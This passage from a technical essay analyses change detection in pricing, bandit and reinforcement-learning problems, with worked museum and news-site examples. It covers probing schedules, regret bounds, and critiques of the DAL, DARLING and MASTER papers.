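The second seller offers a price of 7 to visitors chosen at random, computes a CUSUM from their decisions alone, and adopts 7 permanently when the CUSUM reaches $\log N$. The table assumes that the seller tests the best possible share of visitors. Even so, regret is three times as high as for the seller who also uses a lower threshold. Like a sensor that skips observations at random, the second seller keeps testing at the same low rate after the change, so regret is of order $\sqrt{N\log N}$. The seller with the lower threshold does most of the testing in one stretch, once the first results suggest a change.

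This is a stronger argument for a lower threshold than the warehouse simulations offered, because the gain comes only from the timing of the tests. Both sellers use the same demand models and the same test price, which is also the right price for both after the change. The regrets of the two policies differ by a factor that grows only with $\sqrt{\log N}$, so a regret bound that ignores logarithmic factors would hide the difference.

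### What a prior is worth

If the seller has a prior under which the change comes after 10,000 visitors on average, the expected testing cost before the change is $18.5\times10{,}000/B$. The best $B$ is again 785, even if the season has a million visitors, because the average wait for the change replaces the horizon in the calculation. At this threshold, the seller begins to test when the belief that demand has shifted reaches about 7%. Dalang and Shiryaev's formula for a costly sensor gives nearly the same value.

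Suppose the prior is right, and two sellers each start a season of a million visitors with the statistic at $B$. The seller who uses the prior loses about 470 on average. The seller who guards against the worst case uses a threshold of 7,850 and loses about 2,400, almost all of it through late detection. Knowing how often demand tends to change cuts regret by about four fifths in this example.

If the prior is wrong and the change never comes, the first seller keeps testing 5.9% of visitors all season and loses about 23,600, while the second loses about 2,400. Worst-case protection costs about 1,900 when the prior is right and saves about 21,000 when the change never comes. I would still use a prior based on past shifts in similar markets, but I would cap the total number of tests. A seller with only a hunch about the rate has less reason to trust the prior.

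In this example, the Bayesian and minimax sellers follow the same kind of rule and differ only in $B$, which determines how long they wait between tests.

### Demand that switches back and forth

A prior can do more than set the interval between tests. When demand keeps changing, it can also make it optimal to stop learning.

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) begins with a seller who knows two possible demand curves but not which one is true, and the true curve never changes. A natural but myopic policy is to update the belief after every sale and charge the price that earns most under the current belief. A seller who follows this policy can stop learning before identifying the true curve.

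To see how, make the museum's old curve steeper, so that the two possibilities are

$$d_S(x)=1.25-0.15x\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_F(x)=0.75-0.05x.$$

The curves still cross at a price of 5, where half of all visitors buy, but 5 is now the best price for neither. The best price is 4.17 if demand is steep, earning 2.60 per visitor, and 7 if it is flat, earning 2.80. A seller who considers both equally likely faces the average curve $1-0.1x$, whose best price is exactly 5. Because both curves give the same sales at that price, the seller learns nothing about which is true. The belief stays at 50% and the seller charges 5 forever, losing 0.10 per visitor if demand is steep or 0.30 if it is flat.

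Harrison and colleagues show that a modified myopic policy keeps the total loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. This is possible because the seller has to identify the demand curve only once. When demand changes a single time at an unknown date, the seller has to keep checking for the change, which is why regret in the invisible case grows with $\sqrt N$.

*Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) studies a monopolist who faces an unknown demand curve that keeps switching at random, and who maximises expected discounted profit over an infinite horizon in continuous time. The optimal policy falls into one of two regimes, depending on the discount rate and the rates at which demand switches. In one, the monopolist experiments to an extreme degree and tracks the current demand curve well. In the other, the monopolist experiments moderately,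 tracks demand poorly, and eventually becomes trapped in only part of the range of possible actions. A small change in the discount rate or the switching rates can make the optimal policy jump.

### Why the optimal policy jumps

Such a jump can also occur in the museum example. Suppose demand switches between steep and flat with probability $\lambda$ per visitor in either direction, and the seller discounts revenue at rate $r$ per visitor. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that sales are a continuous stream with a constant amount of noise.

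At a belief of 50%, charging $5+z$ instead of 5 costs $0.1z^2$ in immediate revenue. The evidence it yields is also proportional to $z^2$, so its value is $kz^2$ for some $k$. The net gain is

$$(k-0.1)\,z^2.$$

If $k$ is below 0.1, every test loses money and the seller should charge 5. If $k$ is above 0.1, a larger step is always better, so the seller should charge 3 or 7, the ends of the permitted range, rather than run a cautious test at 5.50.

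The value $k$ depends in turn on what the seller will do with the evidence. Suppose the belief in flat demand is $\tfrac12+y$, with $y$ small, and the seller charges $5+ay$. The expected revenue per visitor, compared with charging 5, changes by about

$$(0.5a-0.1a^2)\,y^2.$$

The first term is the profit from acting on what the seller already knows, and the second is the cost of moving away from 5. At $a=5$ they cancel, so the tests have no net cost. The quantity $y^2$ measures how much the seller knows. It grows as new evidence arrives and decays as old evidence goes out of date. At $a=5$ its average growth rate is $0.0625-4\lambda$ per visitor.

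If that rate exceeds $r$, the seller can accumulate knowledge at no cost faster than discounting reduces its value. Some profitable use of it then lies ahead, and settling at 5 cannot be optimal. So extreme experimentation is certainly best at a belief of 50% if

$$r+4\lambda<0.0625.$$

Extending the calculation to all beliefs shows that settling at 5 is optimal once $r+4\lambda$ exceeds about 0.072. The dividing value lies between the two figures.

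With $r=0.01$, roughly a discount factor of 0.99, an unsure seller should therefore charge 3 or 7 if each kind of demand lasts more than 76 visitors on average, and 5 if it lasts fewer than 65. Somewhere in between, the best price jumps by 2. It jumps because a seller who knows more charges a price further from 5, and that price brings in more evidence. This process sustains itself only above a certain rate of growth, and otherwise dies out.

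The optimal price jumps at the dividing line between the regimes, but the profit it earns does not, so a seller near the line who picks the wrong regime loses little. The choice matters far from the line, and a seller who estimates $\lambda$ badly may end up there without knowing it.

### The trap

In the moderate regime, the seller's price drifts towards 5 as the belief drifts towards 50%. If the belief starts above 50%, the price never falls below 5, because the belief would first have to pass through 50%, where the price is 5 and sales provide no evidence that could move the belief further.

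When the two kinds of demand last unequally long, the seller's belief can cross 50% in only one direction. If flat demand usually lasts longer, a seller at 50% becomes more confident of flat demand simply by waiting. Once the belief has risen above 50%, nothing can bring it back below, so the seller never again charges less than 5. The seller knows that steep demand still returns regularly but accepts the loss, because finding out each time would cost more than it would earn.

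With equal durations, the seller trapped at one price earns about 2.5 per visitor in the long run, compared with 2.7 for a seller who could see every switch. Keeping the price unchanged is still the Bayesian optimum for some values of $r$ and $\lambda$, though an observer might mistake it for a failure to monitor the market.

Such a policy has no middle range in which the seller probes, though the policy in the extreme regime comes closer to having one. There, a seller who is confident that demand is steep charges about 4.17. As doubts grow, the price falls towards 3, which earns less but distinguishes the demand curves better. When the belief in flat demand passes 50%, the price jumps to 7. The seller therefore earns, probes and then adopts the new policy, as in a two-threshold policy, except that the first transition is gradual and every step is reversible. A fixed probing price would approximate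 this reasonably well. However, the probing price is below the old price and the new price is above it, so probing gives the seller no head start if demand has changed, unlike a full warehouse.

The two analyses also reach different conclusions about what to do when a change can't be detected at the current price. If demand changes once and stays changed until the end of a long season, some testing is always worthwhile, because the loss from missing the change is proportional to the time left. If demand soon switches back, the seller can benefit from detecting a change only on the few dozen visitors who arrive before the next switch. A two-threshold policy suits the first problem but can waste money in the second. If switches are frequent enough, its best lower threshold is so high that the seller never tests.

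### When the seller does not know the curves

All of these calculations assume the seller knows both demand curves. Keskin and Zeevi (2015), in *Chasing Demand*, drop that assumption and let an unknown demand curve change repeatedly. They find that the seller loses less revenue when demand changes in bursts than when it changes smoothly by the same total amount. After a burst, the seller can learn the new curve and use it for some time, whereas under smooth drift every estimate is already slightly out of date. Their policy for bursts keeps testing for a change while setting prices, much as the museum's seller does, but an alarm starts a new round of learning because the seller doesn't know the new curve in advance.

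Their seller still has a limit on how much demand can change in total. *Dynamic Pricing with Time-varying Valuations* describes an algorithm that needs no such limit and still achieves the best possible worst-case regret rate. The paper measures regret against an oracle that charges the best price for each customer, so the benchmark changes with demand.

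## Bandits and reinforcement learning with scheduled probing

A seller who does not know the demand curves, and learns only from the prices tried so far, faces a bandit problem. In each round $t$, an agent picks an action $A_t$ and receives a random reward with unknown mean $f_t(A_t)$. The agent doesn't see what the other actions would have earned. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, whose payout rates a gambler can discover only by playing.)

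Suppose the means change at $N$ unknown times and stay constant in between. The usual measure over $T$ rounds is dynamic regret:

$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a f_t(a)-f_t(A_t)\Big)\Big].$$

Regret is measured against an oracle that plays the best action in every round, so it includes the reward lost through late detection of a change and the reward lost while learning the new means afterwards.

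### Why a good learner misses changes

Suppose a news site shows each visitor one of ten headlines. The best one attracts clicks from 30% of visitors and each of the others from 20%. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), shows the headline with the largest value of

$$\bar x_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar x_a$ is the headline's share of clicks so far and $n_a$ is how often the site has shown it. The second term gives rarely shown headlines another chance.

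This rule shows each inferior headline to about 2,300 of the first 500,000 visitors, but to only about 200 of the next 500,000. When nothing changes, showing them less often is better, because further trials would only lose clicks. But if one of these headlines begins to attract 50% of visitors, the site has few chances to detect the change. The number of trials grows only with $\log t$, so the gaps between them grow almost in proportion to $t$.

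A fall in the best headline's click rate is much easier to detect, since the site shows that headline all the time. The dangerous change is an improvement in an action the agent has given up on, because that change is nearly invisible.

### How often to probe

The site can repair this by showing the nine inferior headlines in turn to a fixed share $\alpha$ of visitors, whatever their record. Suppose one of them rises from 20% to 50%. A CUSUM that knows both rates and has its threshold at $\log T$ needs about 60 showings of that headline when $T$ is a million. The nine headlines share the probes equally, so this takes $540/\alpha$ visitors, and each of them costs the site 0.2 clicks on average. Each probe before the change costs 0.1. Over a million visitors, regret is then at most about

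$$100{,}000\,\alpha+\frac{108}{\alpha},$$

which is smallest at $\alpha\approx3.3\%$, where it is about 6,600 clicks.

More generally, let a probe cost $c$, a round of delay cost $\ell_D$, and detection take $n$ observations of each of $K$ actions. With $N$ changes, the total is about

$$c\,\alpha T+\frac{\ell_D N K n}{\alpha},\qquad\text{smallest at}\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\ell_D N K n}{c\,T}}.$$

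If we ignore the slow growth of $n$ with $\log T$, the best probing rate is therefore of order $1/\sqrt T$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$. With a single change, regret grows as $\sqrt T$, as it does in the museum's price tests.

### A schedule for any bandit learner

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, build this balance into a method that works with many existing bandit algorithms. Their method, DAL, knows neither the old means, the new ones nor the number of changes. It works as follows:

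1. Choose a set of $N_e$ probes such that any change worth detecting alters the average result of at least one of them.
2. Play each probe once, then let the learner choose for the rest of a cycle of about $N_e/\alpha$ rounds, and repeat.
3. After each probe, compare its average result before and after every possible change date. The test is a generalised likelihood ratio, so it estimates both averages from the data.
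4. If a test raises an alarm, erase the learner's data and all the test records, and start again.

The probe set can be much smaller than the set of actions. If each action has ten known features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, probing ten suitable actions reveals any change in the weights, even when there are a hundred actions. But a probe set that covers every component of the reward can still miss a change. In one test, the agent picks three of eight items and observes only their total. Three triples could cover all eight items, but if one item rises and another falls by the same amount, the total does not change for any triple that contains both. The agent needs eight triples to rule out such cancellations.

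When there is no outside information about each round, the probing rate is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sqrt{k\,N_e}}{2\sqrt T\,\log^2T},$$

where $k$ is 1 at the beginning and rises by 1 at every restart. It takes the place of the unknown number of changes, so an agent that has restarted three times probes twice as often as at first. False alarms raise the rate too.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

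$$(N+1)\,R_{\mathcal B}\!\left(\frac{T}{N+1}\right)+\bar\Delta\sqrt{N_e(N+1)T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $R_{\mathcal B}(n)$ is the learner's regret over $n$ rounds without a change, and $\bar\Delta$ is the largest possible loss in one round. The first term is the cost of learning afresh in each stable period, and the second covers probes and late detection. If the learner's own regret grows with $\sqrt n$, both terms grow with $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$. For generalised linear bandits, in which the mean reward is a known curve applied to a weighted sum of features, the best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$.

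The theorem requires changes large enough to detect and far enough apart for the probes to find each one. The experiments do not enforce the spacing condition. Over 50,000 rounds, DAL did better than the competing methods across eleven synthetic benchmarks, though its lead narrowed when changes were frequent and it missed more of them. On nine real data sets, including click logs and stock prices, it was the best method or close to it.

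These results are weaker evidence for scheduled probing than they seem. In experiments with a finite set of actions, DAL also tested the learner's own observations for changes, and under the printed schedule the agent rarely plays the probes. With ten probes and 50,000 rounds, the first cycle would last 166,000 rounds if $\log^2T$ means $(\log T)^2$, as it usually does, so the agent would play each probe only once before the first restart. If $\log^2T$ means $\log\log T$, the cycle is about 3,400 rounds.

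Another experiment did isolate the probes, by letting the detector use only their results. It compared playing the probes in a fixed order with a rule that favours those whose recent results suggest a change. With ten probes, each block has 15 slots. The first ten play each probe once, and the rule assigns the other five. At 50,000 rounds, regret was nearly the same, at 3,055 for the fixed order and 3,083 for the rule. At a million rounds, the rule's regret was 13% lower, at 18,320 against 20,989. In detection tests of that length, the rule cut the average delay for detected changes from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and raised the number detected from 13.1 to 13.9 out of 15.7.

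### DARLING: probing when actions move the state

In a Markov decision process, the agent must reach a state before it can test what happens there. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adapts scheduled probing to this case. The process has $S$ states and $A$ actions and runs for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step, and both may change between episodes.

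In DARLING, an ordinary learning algorithm controls most episodes. Once every $1/\alpha_k$ episodes, DARLING instead picks every action in the episode at random. It uses the results only to detect changes, not to train the learner, so any guarantee the learner has for a stable environment still applies between restarts.

DARLING runs two kinds of test on these results for each combination of state, action and step. The first checks whether the average reward has shifted. The second checks for a shift in transitions: for every possible next state, DARLING records a 1 if the process moved there and a 0 if not, then tests whether the share of ones has changed. A change in dynamics can therefore raise an alarm even if immediate rewards stay the same. Any alarm resets the learner and all the test records. The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the problem. A navigation problem with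 84 states, four actions and 18 steps needs 6,048 reward tests and about 508,000 transition tests.

The probing rate is $\alpha_k=\sqrt{kSAH}/(2\sqrt T\log^2T)$, and regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{S\,A\,H^3\,N\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate over all such problems. Their argument splits the $T$ episodes into $N+1$ equal periods and gives the agent a new, hard learning problem in each. Learning one of them costs about $\sqrt{SAH^3T/(N+1)}$, and $N+1$ such costs add up to the bound. The limit thus comes from having to relearn, and would apply even to an agent that knew all the change points.

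The upper bound depends on two assumptions:

- **Separation.** Each stable period must be long enough for the detector to collect data before the next change and to have found the previous one.
- **Reachability.** Random actions must reach every state at every step with probability at least $p_m$. Collecting $n$ observations of one combination then takes up to about $An/(p_m\alpha_k)$ episodes.

As written, the reachability condition cannot hold at the first step, because the episode starts in one given state. The condition makes sense only for states that can occur at the step in question. Even then, $p_m$ can be tiny when reaching a state takes a long sequence of correct actions, but the headline rate is stated as if $p_m$ were a constant.

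The upper and lower bounds also cover different problems. In the lower-bound proof, the changes shrink as $T$ grows, to a size of order $\sqrt{SAHN/T}$. Detecting them would take far more than the $\log T$ observations that the upper bound allows. The matching rates therefore don't prove that DARLING achieves the best possible rate on the problems that make learning hardest.

For problems with infinitely many states, DARLING assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, so it needs to probe only about $d$ state-action pairs at each step. The theory requires a period of random actions after every restart to find suitable pairs. In the first of the linear test problems, this period would last about 56,000 episodes, longer than the whole experiment. In the simulations, Gerogiannis and colleagues chose the pairs directly instead.

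### What DARLING's experiments test

Gerogiannis and colleagues ran DARLING for 50,000 episodes in ten environments, five with a finite table of states and actions and five with linear features. They drew the lengths of the stable periods at random, with an average of about 5,700, 660 or 76 episodes. At the shortest average, runs had a mean of 659 changes. They also tested gradual drift.

DARLING earned the highest total reward in every environment with abrupt changes. It beat methods that restart on a schedule or give old data less weight, even those given information about how much the environment changes. It also beat methods without this information, including MASTER, the main earlier method that restarts when it detects a change. Under drift in the tabular environments, DARLING did better than RestartQ-UCB, the strongest method with this information.

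Detection may not account for much of this success. The detector's threshold after $n$ observations is $\log(n^{3/2}\sqrt T)$. Even if a reward jumps from 0 to 1, the test needs at least 14 observations of the same state, action and step to reach this threshold. The table gives the number of probing episodes that the printed formula allows in a whole run if no restart occurs.

| Tabular environment | Probing episodes if $\log^2T=(\log T)^2$ | Probing episodes if $\log^2T=\log\log T$ |
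|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 10 | 468 |
| DeepSea | 11 | 491 |
| Forked RiverSwim | 20 | 926 |
| FourRoom | 39 | 1,852 |
| NRoom | 75 | 3,572 |

On the usual reading of $\log^2T$, DARLING could never raise an alarm in the first two environments. On the more generous reading, it could detect rare changes. But a stable period of 76 episodes would contain at most about five probing episodes before the first restart, so DARLING could hardly have detected each of the 659 changes. Its lead there probably comes mostly from its learner, the recent algorithm UCB-MQ. A comparison with UCB-MQ without detection would settle the question, but the listed competing algorithms do not include it.

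Random actions can also be poor probes. In the combination lock, the first action leads into one of two chains, and a single wrong action afterwards ends the attempt. The reward is 1 at the end of one chain and 0.25 at the end of the other, and a change swaps these rewards. With two actions to choose from, random play gets the remaining four steps right about once in 16 attempts. An agent that has learned the better chain reaches its end in most episodes, so its rewards are much more informative than those from random probing. They would reveal the swap almost immediately, but DARLING does not use them for detection.

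### The dispute over MASTER

Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published MASTER in 2021. It runs copies of a learner for periods of different lengths, starts them at random times, and restarts when the rewards violate a bound that the learner would satisfy in a stable environment. Later work that builds on it includes *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses MASTER as the expert that a neural network learns to imitate.

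Gerogiannis and colleagues make two criticisms in the DARLING paper. The first is that MASTER's thresholds are far too strict for practical use. In tabular problems, they calculate, MASTER would need at least $1.4\times10^{19}$ episodes before its detector could trigger. The experiments compared DARLING with MASTER over only 50,000 episodes, so MASTER could not have detected any change and was a weak baseline. This does not contradict a theorem about how regret grows as $T$ increases.

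The second criticism concerns the proof of MASTER's regret bound. MASTER flips coins to decide when to start each copy, and it ends a block of copies early if a test raises an alarm. One lemma conditions on the block still being in progress but keeps the original odds of a coin flip. Gerogiannis and colleagues object that the coin flips affect when the block ends, so conditioning changes the odds. They see no easy repair and consider the bound unproven.

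Wei and Luo do not seem to have replied on arXiv, but part of the objection may have an answer. Whether a block is still running at time $t$ depends only on what happened before $t$. The coin that decides whether a copy starts at $t$ has had no effect by then, so knowing that the block is still running should not change the coin's odds. A complete repair would also have to handle another condition in the lemma, which involves the output of the copy in control at time $t$ and so may depend on that coin.

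### When some changes are not worth detecting

DAL and DARLING have guarantees only for changes that are large and far apart. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) drops both conditions in a simpler problem. The agent repeatedly predicts the mean of a noisy sequence, and its loss each time is the squared error. It sees every observation whatever it predicts, so it never has to probe.

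A missed change can make the next one harder to detect. Suppose demand averages 10 one month and 14 the next, and the agent misses the rise. Its average over both months is 12. If demand then falls to 12, comparing the new data with this average shows no difference. Gafni and colleagues call this endogenous confounding, because the agent's failure to discard old data weakens its later tests.

Their algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM, predicts the average of all observations since the last restart. For every way of splitting these into an earlier group of $n_1$ and a later group of $n_2$, it computes

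$$\frac{|\bar X_1-\bar X_2|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}},$$

where $\bar X_1$ and $\bar X_2$ are the averages of the two groups and $\sigma$ measures the noise. It restarts when the largest value crosses a threshold that rises slowly with time.

A missed change causes little loss because the loss grows in proportion to the evidence for the change. After a long stable period, a shift of size $\Delta$ that lasts $n$ steps produces evidence of about $n\Delta^2/\sigma^2$. If the algorithm misses the shift, this evidence has probably stayed below a multiple of $\log T$. The loss from the old prediction is about $n\Delta^2$, so it cannot be much more than $\sigma^2\log T$. Gafni and colleagues prove that the damage to later tests is also at most logarithmic.

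With $N$ changes and a fixed range of means, the algorithm's total regret is at most of order $(N+1)\log T$, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order $(N+1)\log(T/(N+1))$. The algorithm requires the noise level as an input, but not $N$ or $T$. On computer-usage records from Amazon's cloud service, it had lower regret than averages that gradually discount old data or drop it after a fixed time.

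The logarithmic rate does not hold for bandits, where the loss from a wrong choice is usually proportional to the gap $\Delta$, not to its square. The loss from an undetected shift can then be about $\sigma^2\log T/\Delta$, which is large when $\Delta$ is small and the shift lasts long enough. Gafni and colleagues report that under absolute error the lower bound rises to order $\sqrt{NT}$, even though the agent sees every observation. Small, long-lasting changes can therefore produce square-root regret even when the agent has no need to probe.

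### Probing on a schedule or on suspicion

DAL and DARLING fix their probing times in advance and revise them only after a restart, whereas a two-threshold policy probes when the evidence of a change grows.

Scheduled probing protects against invisible changes, which a two-threshold policy based on plain CUSUM would miss. But it can miss a change that reverses before enough probes have accumulated. On the news site, accumulating enough probes takes about 16,000 visitors at the best probing rate. Scheduled probing also misses changes outside the probe set or in states that the probes rarely reach. An agent that probes on suspicion can find a short-lived change much sooner if its ordinary results contain some evidence of the change.

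The methods also need different information. DAL and DARLING need the horizon $T$, a bound on the noise or rewards, and a suitable set of probes. The two-threshold policies need both models, except for the Q-learning version, which instead needs a probe and thresholds suited to the expected change.

The tests of DAL and DARLING did not include a two-threshold policy, and the warehouse experiments did not include scheduled probing. DAL's experiment on choosing probes is only a partial comparison, because it used evidence to decide which probe to play but not when to play one.

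To see what a combination might gain, suppose the news site again knows the two possible click rates and tries the nine inferior headlines on a schedule. After a click, it keeps showing the same headline until that headline's CUSUM returns to zero or reaches the alarm threshold. Before the change, each scheduled trial leads to one extra showing on average. After the change, about three scheduled trials of the improved headline are enough to start a run that ends in an alarm. The best schedule then starts a trial with about 0.5% of visitors, and regret over a million visitors falls from about 6,600 clicks to about 2,200.

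Better-timed probes would help proportionally less if the agent must also relearn its policy. In DAL's regret bound, relearning adds at least as much regret, in order of magnitude, as probing and delay whenever the learner's own regret grows with $\sqrt n$ and the probe set is small enough. Better-timed probes could then reduce regret by a constant or logarithmic factor, but could not make it grow more slowly than $\sqrt{NT}$.
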